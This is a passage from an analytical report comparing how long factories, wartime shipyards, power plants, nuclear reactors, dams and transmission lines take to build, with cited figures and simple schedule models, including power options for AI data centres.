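Tesla built its Shanghai factory on an 86-hectare site with no existing plant to convert. It signed an agreement with the city in July 2018, bought the land that year and officially began construction on 7 January 2019, according to SHEITC's *China-made Tesla Model Y Project was officially launched in Shanghai*. The B1M's *Progress on Tesla's Shanghai "Gigafactory" Revealed* says preparatory work had begun in December 2018. Production started in October 2019, and Tesla delivered the first 15 cars, all to employees, on 30 December, as Fortune's *Tesla Just Delivered Its First China-Built Cars in Shanghai* (2019) reported. Production therefore started nine months after the official start of construction, and the first deliveries came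 17 months after the agreement.

The authorities moved quickly on Tesla's Shanghai factory. They scheduled ten working days for public consultation on its environmental impact, according to iiab.live's *Gigafactory Shanghai*, and the construction permit allowed work from the end of December. PMI's *Most Influential Projects 2020* (2020) reports that it took 168 working days to get from permitting to the last electrical work, on a factory that draws its power from the public grid. Chinese banks lent much of the money. One set of approvals came late and delayed deliveries after production had begun, according to Saleem's *Tesla has Commenced Model 3 Deliveries From its Shanghai Gigafactory*.

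Tesla already made the same car in California, so it was copying a product and a process it knew. It also kept the first phase small, planning to make 150,000 cars a year with battery cells from outside suppliers (InsideEVs, 2020). *Tesla Gigafactory 3 Construction Progress October 4, 2019* shows the steel frame of another building still going up (Kane, 2019).

The factory cost about $2 billion, and there is little sign that building it quickly led to waste or rework. Tesla later built a battery-storage factory in the same district at a similar pace, delivering a first product nine months after construction started in May 2024, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles*. Foreign chipmakers have also built quickly in China, so local builders and officials probably deserve much of the credit.

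### Liberty ships and the Hanford reactor

Between 1941 and 1945, American yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels with a single standard design. Each yard's first ships took over six months from keel laying to delivery, but by late 1943 this had fallen to 30 days, according to the University of Houston. Output per worker rose by about 40% a year.

Economists usually attributed this to learning by doing, in which workers got better with each ship they built. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) used records from Calship, one of the largest yards, to show that practice was only part of the explanation. The yard also gave each worker more equipment and let quality fall, which made ships more likely to develop fractures that endangered their crews.

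The most famous Liberty ship, the Robert E. Peary, went from keel laying to launch in under five days, according to SS John W. Brown's *The Yards That Built Liberty Ships*. That time excludes the work of assembling large sections elsewhere in the yard before the keel was laid. An average ship took 592,000 hours of labour. Completing that work in 28 days, the best time at the Bethlehem-Fairfield yard, would have required more than 2,600 eight-hour shifts a day for a single ship.

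The government also built the shipyards quickly. At Richmond, California, crews finished some ships before the shipyard was complete, according to Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade*.

The B Reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, was the world's first full-scale nuclear reactor, built for the US Army to make plutonium for bombs. Construction began between August and October 1943, depending on the account, and the reactor first ran 11 to 13 months later, on 26 September 1944. The government had already taken the land early in 1943 and ordered about 1,500 residents to leave. At the peak, more than 40,000 people worked on the wider site.

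The chemical company DuPont built the reactor while its engineers were still designing parts of the plant. The engineers allowed for mistakes by including 2,004 fuel channels instead of the roughly 1,500 the physicists had requested. Soon after starting up, the reactor shut down because xenon, a by-product of fission, was absorbing the neutrons that kept the reaction going. Operators overcame this by loading fuel into the spare channels, and the reactor reached its designed power in February 1945.

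B Reactor was also simpler than a nuclear power station. It had no turbines or generators, and its cooling water went back into the Columbia River. The government put off dealing with much of the waste, and the clean-up of Hanford continues today.

### Would this work for a fab or a transmission line?

None of these builders had to find a buyer before starting. The government ordered the ships and the plutonium, xAI wanted Colossus for its own models, and Tesla already sold the car it planned to make. The builders could therefore order materials and begin work before the design or the permanent power supply was ready, and accept that some of the work might need redoing.

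Their priority over other projects is harder to copy. Wartime officials could send scarce steel and labour to the ships and to Hanford, but only by delaying other projects. xAI paid for a similar advantage. Cleanview reports that xAI's main turbine rental company has committed 67% of its order book to xAI, so few other data centres could have rented on that scale from the same firm.

A fab owner could use many of the same methods, such as night shifts, temporary power and a design that builders have used before. Tesla's factory is the most useful precedent, since it made a proven product in a place with fast builders and quick permits. xAI's shortcut worked because chips run as well on power from trailer-mounted generators as on grid power. But no company offers short-term rentals of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and a tent would not keep out the dust and vibration that ruin wafers.

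Opening in stages also helps a fab less than a data centre. xAI could start computing with a quarter of its first 100,000 GPUs, but a fab that lacks even one type of tool can't finish a wafer. Rushed work is also riskier in a fab, because a fault at one step can ruin every wafer that passes through it, whereas Colossus kept running while xAI replaced its cooling.

These methods would work less well for a long transmission line. The builder has no existing structure to start from, as xAI had with the empty Electrolux factory, and the line can't carry power from end to end until all of it is built. Night shifts would speed up construction, but the builder first needs the right to cross every property on the route. The Army took the land it needed at Hanford, and a government willing to do the same for a power line could probably save years. xAI and Crusoe avoided the problem by generating power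 close to their data centres.

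## How long does it take to build gas, solar, wind, battery and hydroelectric plants?

A grid battery can take as little as a year to build. A solar or wind farm usually takes two to six years from the first plans, and a very large dam can take well over a decade. Gas plants used to be among the faster plants to build, but a large new one now takes four to six years because the buyer has to wait for a turbine.

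The first column of figures below gives the lead time that the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) sets for each type of plant in its forecasting model, as listed in *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2025* (2025). The second column gives longer estimates from other sources, which include more of the preparation.

| Plant | EIA's model, US, 2025 | Whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 1 year | 2–3 years (US) |
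| Solar | 2 years | 3–6 years (US); 41 months (Australia) |
| Gas, simple-cycle | 2 years | 40 months (US), if the turbine is on time |
| Gas, combined-cycle | 3 years | 42 months (US), if the turbine is on time |
| Onshore wind | 3 years | 53 months (Australia) |
| Offshore wind | 4 years | 12 years |
| Hydroelectric | 4 years | – |

EIA's times are assumptions, and they probably cover little more than construction. Gorgian's longer range for solar also includes two to four years of development. He says the critical paths for a solar project are the grid connection and permits, including approval from local communities.

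Solar projects in Australia follow a similar pattern. They take about 41 months, including 21 for construction and commissioning, according to ESD News' *Renewable projects are getting built faster*. That leaves about 20 months for design and approvals. The consultancy Thunder Said Energy suggests a rough split of 40% planning, 50% construction and 10% commissioning and ramp-up, but its data also cover power lines, mines and gas terminals. It finds that the best projects of each kind are about 50% faster than the average.

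Estimates for wind vary more. The Australian figure of 53 months comes from a study of 170 wind and solar projects completed between 2000 and 2023, described in Western Sydney University's *Renewable projects are getting built faster*. Wind farms started before 2016 took more than 88 months. The Energy Institute's *Wind and solar development time could be halved* gives ten years for onshore wind and twelve for offshore, and estimates that simpler planning and permitting could cut these to 4.5 and 5.5 years. Australian builders already take about 4.5 years on land, so the onshore estimate looks achievable.

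At the other extreme, IEEFA's *The Misguided Stampede to Build Gas Power Plants* (2026) says developers can build wind and solar projects in 18 to 36 months because the hardware is readily available. IEEFA is arguing against new gas plants. Its range is most plausible for a project that already has its site and permits.

### Are builders getting faster?

In Australia, the total time to develop and build a solar plant has halved, from as much as 83 months before 2011. Construction and commissioning now take 21 months instead of 18 because of recent changes in regulation, so all of the time saved must have come from the stages before construction.

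The largest international study is *A global analysis of renewable energy project commissioning timelines*, in which Gumber, Zana and Steffen (2024) examined 12,475 projects in 48 countries. They measured the time from the permit to the start of operation, which leaves out most of the stage where Australian developers improved. Between 2005 and 2022, this time grew by about half a year for solar and about a year for onshore wind, according to pv magazine's *PV commissioning times up by 6 months over past 20 years* (2024). Solar was still the quickest type. More experienced developers finished wind and solar projects sooner, but project size made no significant difference.

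Comparing the United States with China is harder for power plants than for fabs. Gumber and colleagues group countries by membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries that doesn't include China, and completion times lengthened in both groups. They also found that a domestic or state-owned developer may speed up a project. That would help China, where state companies build much of the power supply, but the finding doesn't show how many months it would save.

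### Why a solar farm goes up faster than a dam

A solar farm consists of the same few parts repeated thousands of times. Workers drive steel posts into the ground, bolt frames to them, attach the panels and connect the cables. Crews can work in different fields at once, so an owner who wants twice the capacity can hire twice as many crews. This is probably why Gumber and colleagues found that size had no significant effect on how long solar projects take, although the average project in their data was only 17 MW in OECD countries and 34 MW elsewhere. A farm of several hundred megawatts may still have to wait for a big transformer or a new power line.

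Batteries are even simpler to install because most of the assembly happens in a factory. A typical 60 MW system comes as 48 containers, which crews set on concrete pads and connect. If two containers arrive late, the other 46 can start working.

Wind farms are also built from repeated units, but each turbine needs a deep foundation, a road wide enough for the blades and time with a very large crane. Offshore crews need special ships and calm weather.

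A gas plant has a few large machines instead. EIA's larger model plant produces 1,227 MW with two gas turbines, two boilers that recover heat from the exhaust, and one steam turbine. Hiring more crews helps little if one of the gas turbines is missing, because half the plant depends on it.

Workers have to build a dam as a single structure, from the bottom up. They divert the river, dig down to sound rock and then place concrete in layers. Concrete gives off heat as it sets, so it can crack if they pour too fast. The dam can't hold back enough water to run the turbines until it reaches a certain height, and then the reservoir has to fill. The ground under a river is also hard to survey in advance, which helps explain why hydroelectric projects finish 27 months late on average, while solar projects average about a month if they are late at all, according to pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries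 highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025).

EIA's four-year figure for hydroelectricity is a poor guide to large dams because its model plant produces only 100 MW, and some of the data behind its costs come from a survey of existing dams without generators. Builders started work on China's Three Gorges Dam, the world's largest power station, in 1994. Its first generators started running in 2003 and the last of its main ones in 2012.

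### Gas plants and the wait for a turbine

A simple-cycle gas plant burns gas in a turbine, much like a jet engine, to drive a generator. A combined-cycle plant also uses the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. It gets more electricity from the same amount of gas, but there is more to build.

Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, use 40 months for a simple-cycle plant and 42 for a combined-cycle one. Both include permitting, design, construction and testing. Much of this can go ahead while the manufacturer makes the turbine, but the authors estimate that 30% of the work has to come after delivery. The plant therefore takes the longer of two times:

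plant time = max(base schedule, turbine wait + 0.3 × base schedule)

They assume that the turbine takes 36 months to arrive, based on the fastest time a manufacturer has reported. A simple-cycle plant then takes 36 + 12 = 48 months. But Noble, who manages gas turbine research at EPRI, wrote in 2026 that large turbines take more than five years from order to delivery. Putting 60 months into the same formula adds two years:

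| Turbine wait | Simple-cycle plant (months) | Combined-cycle plant (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 28 months or less | 40 | 42 |
| 36 months | 48 | 49 |
| 60 months | 72 | 73 |

When the wait for a turbine is five years, permitting and foundation work for a simple-cycle plant can slip by 32 months without delaying the plant. Faster permitting would therefore save no time for an owner willing to order the turbine before the permit arrives.

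Other estimates suggest that five years is closer to current conditions than three. GridLab's *Gas Turbine Costs Report* (2025) found that new combined-cycle plants often could not start operating before 2030 or 2031. Robb (2026) reported in *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power* that newly ordered turbines would be delivered in 2032. If the work after delivery takes another year, a plant ordered in 2026 would start operating in 2033. Some large gas plants will open well before then because their owners reserved a place in the production schedule earlier.

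All of these times are longer than EIA's two and three years, even without a turbine delay. EIA's model would have allowed a new combined-cycle plant to start in 2027, but GridLab's findings make that very unlikely for anyone who had not already ordered the turbine.

### How much is early power worth?

For a data centre, waiting for cheap electricity can cost more than paying for expensive electricity now. Newkirk and colleagues estimated how much more by designing a power supply for 100,000 GPUs at each of 4,317 places across the continental United States. They compared a grid connection with three off-grid options:

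- solar panels and batteries with ordinary alternating current (AC)
- solar panels and batteries with direct current (DC)
- gas turbines with diesel backup

Each off-grid system had to meet the full demand for at least 99% of the hours in a year. Panels, batteries and chips all use direct current, so the DC design needs no equipment to convert power to AC and back. This makes it 18% cheaper than the AC design on average.

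If time doesn't matter, the grid is usually cheapest. At a site in West Texas, power from the DC solar system costs $0.27 per kilowatt-hour, while the study's price for industrial grid power in Texas is about $0.055.

The authors then added the value of the computing that the owner loses while waiting. They used a rental price of $2.40 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. For 100,000 of them, that comes to $240,000 an hour, or about $175 million a month. The adjusted cost of energy is:

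adjusted cost = (building costs + running costs + lost computing) ÷ energy delivered

The study discounts both costs and energy at 7% a year, so that later years count for less.

A data centre with 100,000 GPUs draws roughly 100 MW on average. At the Texas prices, solar power would cost an extra $0.215 per kilowatt-hour, or about $190 million a year, which is only slightly more than the value of one month's computing. If solar lets the data centre start a year before the grid connection, the value of that year's computing would cover the extra cost of power for about eleven years, before discounting.

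DC solar is the cheapest option in 85% of locations once the cost of lost computing is included. The grid is cheapest in nearly all the others, where power is cheap, connections are quick or sunshine is poor. Gas is cheapest almost nowhere. These results assume that solar takes 24 months, gas about 48 months and a grid connection 2.5 to 5 years, depending on the state. DC solar would still be cheaper than the grid in half of the locations if the GPUs were worth $1.61 an hour instead of $2.40.

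A five-year turbine wait hardly affects this ranking, since gas was already the worse choice. But two more years without power would cost an owner who chose gas another $4.2 billion in lost computing, before discounting.

Building gas plants faster matters more. If a gas plant took only 36 months to build, DC solar would win in about 55% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%. According to the paper, very early turbine delivery or more overlap between tasks could make a 36-month build possible. But by the paper's formula, a plant takes at least 40 months even with the turbine already on site, so the owner would also have to shorten the rest of the work.

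### Could an off-grid solar system really be ready in 24 months?

Some evidence from the solar industry supports a 24-month timeline. A solar designer told Newkirk and colleagues that a large project with batteries takes 16 to 24 months, with an average of 18. A storage expert estimated that a large order of battery materials takes 12 months to be delivered. An off-grid system also does not need a grid connection, which Gorgian identified as one of the two main causes of delay.

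But the study assumes that the owner can get enough land without delay. One of its designs, for a sunny site in southern California, needs 447 MW of solar panels to supply a data centre with a peak demand of 65 MW. At the study's 4.17 acres per megawatt, the panels would take up about 1,860 acres (7.5 square kilometres). At the same ratio, a 1 GW data centre would need about 115 square kilometres, and more in a cloudier place. Buying or leasing that much land from many owners, then getting local approval, could easily take longer than installing the panels.

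If solar took 48 months, it would be no faster than a gas plant with a three-year turbine wait, though still two years faster than one with a five-year wait. Gas is generally cheaper for large data centres when speed doesn't matter.

The DC equipment is a smaller risk to the schedule because an owner could use the AC design instead, which also takes 24 months. Some of the DC design's safety devices are not yet on the market, and systems above 100 MW still need testing, according to the paper. The AC design costs about nine cents more per kilowatt-hour on average, so the extra yearly cost equals the value of roughly two weeks of lost computing.

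Early power also has little value until the building and the chips are ready. Amazon's New Carlisle and Crusoe's Abilene sites both started computing about 16 months after the first site work, so a power supply that took 24 months to build would have delayed them. Waiting four years for a gas plant would have left the chips idle for much of that time.

### What builders use when they cannot wait

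The quickest option is to rent gas turbines mounted on trailers. xAI used them to get its first Memphis data centre running about four months after work began. Newkirk and colleagues didn't include rentals in their comparison, so their result applies only to owners choosing between permanent power supplies.

In a permanent gas plant, a substitute for the large turbine has to arrive within about 28 months to avoid delaying a 40-month project. Arriving earlier saves no time unless the owner also speeds up the rest of the plant. Noble gives delivery times of 18 to 36 months for smaller turbines, so some would arrive in time. Smaller turbines suit data centres that grow in steps of 20 to 40 MW, but they use more fuel per unit of electricity. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that power from a small gas plant of 10 to 20 MW costs $0.25 to $0.30 per kilowatt-hour, about the same as power from their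 West Texas solar system.

A buyer can avoid the manufacturing queue by choosing a refurbished turbine. If one is available within 28 months, a simple-cycle plant takes 40 months to build, compared with 72 for a plant with a new large turbine. Piston engines delivered within 28 months would save the same amount of time. Either type of plant could be running in two years, which is EIA's schedule for simple-cycle plants, if the machines arrived within about 17 months. Engines also let the owner start with a few units and add more later.

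Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. EIA assumes a 10 MW fuel-cell plant takes three years, a year longer than a simple-cycle gas plant. If so, fuel cells save time only for a buyer who would otherwise wait a long time for a turbine. But they come as factory-made units, so a supplier with units in stock could probably deliver a working plant much faster.

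Robb reports that some data centre developers are going back to an older technology, buying packaged boilers that arrive largely assembled and using the steam to drive a turbine. This avoids the queue for gas turbines but wastes more fuel. Newkirk and colleagues assume that a steam cycle turns 34% of its heat into electricity, compared with nearly 60% for a combined-cycle gas plant. The boilers, steam turbines and cooling equipment also need substantial on-site work, so installation will probably take longer than the four months xAI took with trailers.

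Batteries take only one to three years to build, but they have to get their electricity from somewhere else. They are most useful to a data centre whose grid connection can supply enough power for most of the day but not at peak demand. Texas added 3,067 MW of batteries and 1,154 MW of gas turbines and engines in the period covered by Inside Climate News' *So Much Solar*, a list of plants that started operating in 2026.

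Each of these options can run short if enough builders choose it. Newkirk and colleagues expect data centres to eventually use up the available rental turbines and spare grid capacity. Batteries depend on an existing supply chain, and the team's storage expert estimated that building a new supply chain, for example after a ban on exports, would take 18 to 36 months.

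## Why do nuclear reactors and other very large projects take so long?

Some large nuclear reactors take five years to build, while others take seventeen. Construction time usually means the time from first concrete, when crews pour the base of the reactor building, to grid connection, when the plant first sends out electricity. It excludes licensing, site preparation, and the months of testing between grid connection and commercial operation.

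The six reactors below are all pressurised water reactors, which keep water under enough pressure to carry heat away from the fuel without boiling.

| Reactor | First concrete | Grid connection | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhangzhou 2, China | September 2020 | November 2025 | 62 |
| Saeul 3, South Korea | April 2017 | after April 2026 | over 108 |
| Vogtle 3, United States | March 2013 | April 2023 | 121 |
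| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | August 2005 | March 2022 | 199 |
| Flamanville 3, France | December 2007 | December 2024 | 204 |
| Hinkley Point C 1, United Kingdom | December 2018 | – | 85 by January 2026, unfinished |

Construction times vary almost as much among reactors that joined the grid in the same year. In 2025 they ranged from 62 months for Zhangzhou 2 to 163 months for Rajasthan 7 in India, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026). The UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA (2026), still listed both British reactors at Hinkley Point C as unfinished in January 2026.

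Average construction times for reactors also differ between countries. Between 1996 and 2016, builders took an average of 46 months in Japan, 56 in South Korea and 68 in China, according to IAEA figures in The Korea Times' *Seoul has second-fastest nuke plant construction time worldwide* (2016). The American Nuclear Society's *China's nuclear power capacity nearly doubled in 10 years* (2026) reports an average of six years in China and nine worldwide from 2012 to 2021. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, the median in Europe reached 13 years, according to Gregory's analysis in the trade magazine ENR.

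Pouring concrete and making heavy forgings must take some minimum time, but the Japanese average shows that this minimum is less than four years from first concrete. Most of the time spent building Vogtle, Olkiluoto and Flamanville was therefore not needed for the physical work.

### The same designs in different countries

China is much slower when it builds an unfamiliar design. Its first AP1000, the Westinghouse design that Vogtle also uses, took 110 months at Sanmen, only 11 months less than Vogtle 3. Its first EPR, the design also used at Hinkley Point, took 103 months at Taishan, about half as long as the EPRs at Olkiluoto in Finland and Flamanville in France.

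Vogtle 3 took 59 months longer to build than Zhangzhou 2, and an unfamiliar design could therefore explain about 48 of those months. Flamanville 3 took 142 months longer, but an unfamiliar design could explain only 41 of them. This split is rough because Zhangzhou 2 has a different, Chinese design and its builders had about a decade more practice than those at Sanmen and Taishan.

China builds reactors in batches of 6 to 10 and increasingly makes the main components itself, according to a US government analysis described in Newswav's *China's nuclear generation capacity increased by 87% in a decade*. Chinese firms have taken five to seven years to build reactors both at home and abroad. That suggests much of their speed comes from the firms themselves, whereas a chip fab's location seemed to matter more than who owned it. The World Nuclear Association also attributes fast construction to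 building standard designs in series, although as an industry body it has an interest in showing that reactors can be built quickly.

### How South Korea slowed down

South Korea has plenty of experience building reactors and a standard design, but its reactors now take much longer to build than they used to. Shin-Kori 1 and 2 took about four and a half to five years, and Saeul 1 and 2 took seven to ten, according to the Union of Informed Citizens' *Nuclear reactors in operation since 2010* (2026).

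Saeul 3 has the same design, engineering firm and main equipment supplier as Saeul 1 and 2. Construction began in April 2017, and commercial operation was due in March 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Third unit at Korea's Saeul plant starts up*. The reactor sustained its first chain reaction in April 2026, nine years after construction began.

Within months, a new government opposed to nuclear power had the work suspended. A jury of 471 citizens heard evidence for three months before 59.5% of them voted to resume. Power Magazine's *Saeul 3's Nine-Year Nuclear Odyssey to Operation* (2026) lists several later causes of delay, including a 52-hour limit on the working week and design changes after a 2016 earthquake. The owner then redesigned the wastewater plant because of changes to environmental law, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Commission Requests Additional Data... To Be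 Resubmitted on December 30*.

The owner applied for an operating licence in August 2020, received it at the end of December 2025 and began loading fuel three weeks later, so by the end the licence was probably holding up the reactor. Nobody has published an estimate of how long the licence would have delayed the reactor if construction had gone faster, so we can't simply count the five-year review as five years of delay.

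Gregory calls delays to nuclear plants "bureaucratic and managerial". That fits much of what happened at Saeul 3, but some of the extra work made the plant stronger. For example, the reactor building's walls are 15 centimetres thicker than in earlier plants, and an additional generator can supply power if an earthquake cuts off the grid.

Testing has caused further delay. The World Nuclear Association's *South Korea* (2026) reports that the owner was aiming for commercial operation in October 2026, but that an operator's error shut the reactor down in August and a steam leak shut it down again in September.

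### Vogtle 3 and 4

The two new reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, are the first that American builders have started and finished in more than 30 years. How late they were depends on which plan one compares them with:

| Date of commercial operation | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned in the 2008 contract | April 2016 | April 2017 |
| Approved by the state regulator in January 2018 | November 2021 | November 2022 |
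| Forecast by an independent monitor in mid-2018 | March 2023 | March 2024 |
| Actual | July 2023 | April 2024 |

The plans and the forecast come from the Vogtle Monitoring Group's *Reasonableness and Prudence Report* (2023), written for the regulator's staff. The final date for Unit 4 comes from S&P Global (2024). Unit 3 was 87 months later than the first plan, 20 months later than the second and four months later than the monitor's forecast.

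Part of the 87-month delay arose before construction began. Work on Unit 3 started in March 2013, according to World Nuclear News' *Vogtle in-service dates and cost forecast revised*. That left 37 months until the original finishing date, nine months less than even Japanese builders took on average. Georgia Power, the largest owner, lists licensing delays after the 2011 Fukushima accident among the causes.

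The planners had also expected many other AP1000s to be built. Between 2007 and 2009, American utilities applied for licences to build seven pairs of them, and the estimates assumed that these projects would share engineering costs and a factory for prefabricated modules. Westinghouse, which had agreed to build the reactors for an essentially fixed price, went bankrupt in March 2017, and by the end of July Vogtle was the only project left. Two AP1000s in South Carolina were abandoned partway through construction, as Newsday's *How Georgia and South Carolina nuclear reactors ran so far off course* recounts, so they are not included in averages of finished reactors.

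Georgia Power says the country had lost most of its nuclear workforce and that a substantial amount of work had to be redone because it was done poorly. Some modules also had to be redesigned. The federal regulator had approved the reactor design in advance. This prevented old safety disputes from reopening during construction, but it also meant that minor changes on site often needed a licence amendment.

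After the bankruptcy, Southern Nuclear, a sister company of the utility, took over and set its crews an earlier target than the dates the state had approved. Georgia Power defends this as a deliberate way to keep people productive and expose problems early. The Vogtle Monitoring Group argues that it made the project slower and more expensive, because managers kept rearranging the work to meet milestones that were never achievable.

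Crews normally pull cables through a building in bulk, but at Vogtle they sometimes pulled a single cable to one component so that testing could start early. When they came back with the remaining cables, they often damaged the first one and had to reopen sealed holes in the walls. Managers also postponed quality inspections while counting the work as complete, then found faults that crews had to fix. When output fell behind, managers added more staff than the site could use efficiently.

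The Vogtle Monitoring Group blames these practices for nearly all of a $4 billion cost increase after 2018. It is less clear how much they delayed completion. Unit 3 was finished only four months later than the group had forecast, and the pandemic may have caused up to four months of delay. But the group based its forecast partly on how slowly crews were installing pipes and cables, so the forecast may already have included some of the delay from bad management.

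Unit 4 took just as long to build as Unit 3, although it should have benefited from practice and the group says managers corrected many of the earlier mistakes. Construction of the two units started eight months apart, and Unit 4 entered service nine months after Unit 3, instead of the planned twelve. The units shared a site and a workforce, so the problems at Unit 3 probably delayed Unit 4 too.

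### A model of the extra months

Vogtle's records don't separate the delay into causes. Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for a hypothetical American reactor in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*. They started from two cost models that an engineering firm drew up for a plant entering service in 1987. They set out to explain why the plant takes 98 months to build with typical American experience but 72 if the project goes well, a difference of 26 months.

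They first estimated how much extra work the slower project needed. Designers' mistakes multiply the work by 1.127, contractors' mistakes by 1.063 and starting with an unfinished design by 1.107, which together multiply it by about 1.33. They then assumed that workers were only 75% as productive, based on reports that work at Vogtle took 1.3 to 1.4 times the planned hours. The project therefore needs 1.33 ÷ 0.75 = 1.77 times as much labour.

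Extra labour doesn't lengthen a project in proportion, because managers can add crews and some jobs can run in parallel. The model uses this rule:

new duration = original duration × (0.7 + 0.3 × labour multiplier)

With a multiplier of 1.77, the 72 months become about 88.6. Rework and low productivity thus account for 16.6 of the extra months, split almost evenly.

The paper attributes the other 9.4 months to late deliveries, but this figure is the remainder after subtracting the model's other causes, and no delivery records support it. The model does not include lawsuits, political decisions or labour shortages, so any delay from those would also be counted as late deliveries. The result depends heavily on the 0.3 in the rule, which comes from a separate study of reactor designs. If it were 0.4, rework and low productivity would account for about 22 months, leaving only four for late deliveries.

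Forsyth and colleagues call the model a stylized exercise, and it is more useful for showing how delays spread than for assigning blame. Suppose a parts maker finds that a drawing gives the wrong tolerances. The drawing goes back to the designers, the parts maker waits for the correction, and the crew on site waits for the part. The owner pays all of them for the lost time, plus more interest on its loans. One drawing error can therefore leave workers idle at several companies, and each company may blame another.

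Even if its builders avoided every mistake, this reactor would still take 72 months. Zhangzhou 2, one of the fastest real reactors, reached the grid in 62.

### Why other large projects finish late

Large dams also tend to run late. In *Should we build more large dams?*, Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2014) collected records of 245 large dams built in 65 countries between 1934 and 2007. They measured the time from approval by the main financiers and decision makers to full commercial operation. About eight in ten dams finished late. The average dam took 44% longer than planned and the median 27%, so a minority of very late projects pulled up the average.

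Large projects may take longer than planned for two reasons. One is optimism. People who plan a dam, for example, think through its particular steps and pay too little attention to how long similar dams have taken. The other is deception. Promoters give a low estimate because they know an honest one might lose them the project. It is difficult to tell the two apart in practice.

A proposed remedy for overoptimistic schedules is reference class forecasting, in which planners start from the results of comparable finished projects. A planner at Vogtle could have used the 98 months that the typical 1987 reactor took. Counting from March 2013, the forecast for Unit 3 would have been May 2021, five years later than the original plan but still two years too early.

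Optimistic schedules can't fully explain why these projects take so long, because a bad estimate makes a project late without slowing the work. Flamanville 3 was 12 years late, according to Energi Media's *'Revival' interrupted*. With a realistic schedule, it would still have taken 17 years to build unless the owner had also changed how the work was done.

Large projects are also exposed to more bad luck because they take longer. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of an event that stops work, such as a bankruptcy or a change of government. A two-year solar project then has a 19% chance of at least one stoppage, compared with 57% for an eight-year reactor. Each stoppage also extends the period in which another can happen. Vogtle went through a contractor's bankruptcy and a pandemic, while most solar farms are finished too quickly to go through both. This may partly explain why dams overrun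 their schedules by so much more than solar farms.

### Disputes over the evidence

Sovacool and Cooper argued in 2013 that reference class forecasting, which relies on past projects, captures the general risk of a type of project but misses what is particular to one site. They also argued that it may be unreliable for rare megaprojects because they have few precedents. Ansar and colleagues responded to the first objection by testing 36 features of dams and their countries, including height, planned cost and whether the contractor was local. They accepted that forecasts for unprecedented projects are less certain, but argued that the method is still useful.

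The second answer is reasonable for a dam or a reactor of a familiar type. It is weaker for the first reactor of a new design, which is when planners most need help. A forecaster in 2008, for example, would have had no finished AP1000s to learn from.

The sample may also not be representative, although the paper describes it that way and it includes every large dam for which the researchers could find reliable figures. Of its 245 dams, 26, or 11%, are "major" dams, which are exceptionally tall or bulky or have enormous reservoirs. Worldwide, only about 300 of 45,000 large dams, or 0.7%, are major. If the biggest dams run later than ordinary ones, the sample exaggerates the typical delay. Most of the records also came from development banks and American public agencies, so dams that governments elsewhere built with their own money may be missing.

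The reported delay depends just as much on which estimate it is measured against. Ansar and colleagues compare each result with the estimate made when the owner decided to build, which is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to approve a new dam. An owner who revises the schedule halfway through, as at Vogtle, can report a much smaller delay by measuring from the new one.

The paper also warns against applying its results to nuclear power, which would need its own reference class. The reactor data show a pattern in the same direction as the dam data, but the percentages for dams shouldn't be applied to reactors.

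### Would it help to build the same thing repeatedly?

A builder who repeats a design can start with finished drawings and crews who have learned from earlier mistakes. Research by Komanoff, cited by Forsyth and colleagues, found that in older American data, construction time was 7% shorter for each doubling of the number of plants an engineering firm had designed. At that rate, a firm whose first reactor took 98 months would build its eighth in about 79. That saving is useful but slow to arrive, because the firm needs orders for eight reactors to reach it.

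Chinese experience suggests that repetition can save more. Zhangzhou 2 took 48 months less to build than China's first AP1000, a far larger saving than Komanoff's rule would predict for a handful of reactors. Some of the saving must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from suppliers who also had steady orders, or from a simpler design.

A factory can make large sections of a reactor, called modules, while crews prepare the site, which shortens the work there. Georgia Power says the modules at Vogtle did eventually shorten construction on site compared with the previous generation of plants. But the factory first had to set up a nuclear quality programme, and its early modules needed rework. Supplying fourteen reactors might have justified that effort. Only the two at Vogtle were left to supply, so builders had few chances to use what they had learned. Solar panels avoid this problem because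 even one solar farm uses thousands of them.

Building the same design repeatedly also depends on the rules staying the same. In the 1970s and 1980s, the American regulator ordered repeated design changes to half-built reactors, so plants that began as copies ended up different. Licensing reform could help with this, though it would not have prevented the cable damage at Vogtle.

Forsyth and colleagues add that countries such as China and South Korea benefit from having fewer separate companies on a project, and so fewer disputes over who pays for a mistake. South Korea still had closely linked firms and was repeating its own design when it built Saeul 3, but the reactor took about twice as long as the country's earlier average.

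South Korea has scheduled about seven years for each of the next two reactors of the same type, more than two years longer than its builders used to need. Construction of Shin Hanul 3 began in May 2025 and Shin Hanul 4 followed a year later, with completion expected in 2032 and 2033.

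## Why does a transmission line take a decade?

A long power line in the United States typically takes about ten years from proposal to operation, though construction may take only three or four years. The US Department of Energy's *Transmission Impact Assessment* (Wiser, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) cites the ten-year figure from a review of more than 30 lines begun since 2005, some of which took 15 years or more.

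*Expanding transmission infrastructure to achieve low-cost, reliable, and abundant energy* (Berlin and Willey, 2026) says those lines took an average of ten years to get their permits. This misreads the original figure, which includes the time to complete the line. The paper's other estimate, six and a half years for permits, is more plausible because it would leave about three and a half years for everything else.

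### What has to happen

A grid operator or utility first models future power flows and decides that the region needs a new line. Utilities and regulators then settle who pays for it, usually through charges on customers' bills. The developer picks a route, surveys it and prepares applications. State regulators judge whether the line is necessary, whether its benefits justify its cost and how it would affect the land. Federal agencies do their own review if the line crosses federal land or uses federal money.

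The developer needs a right of way across every property on the route, and opponents can sue at several stages. Crews then pour foundations, put up towers and string the wires, while others build the substations, whose transformers may take years to arrive.

| Stage | Time for a large US project |
|---|---|
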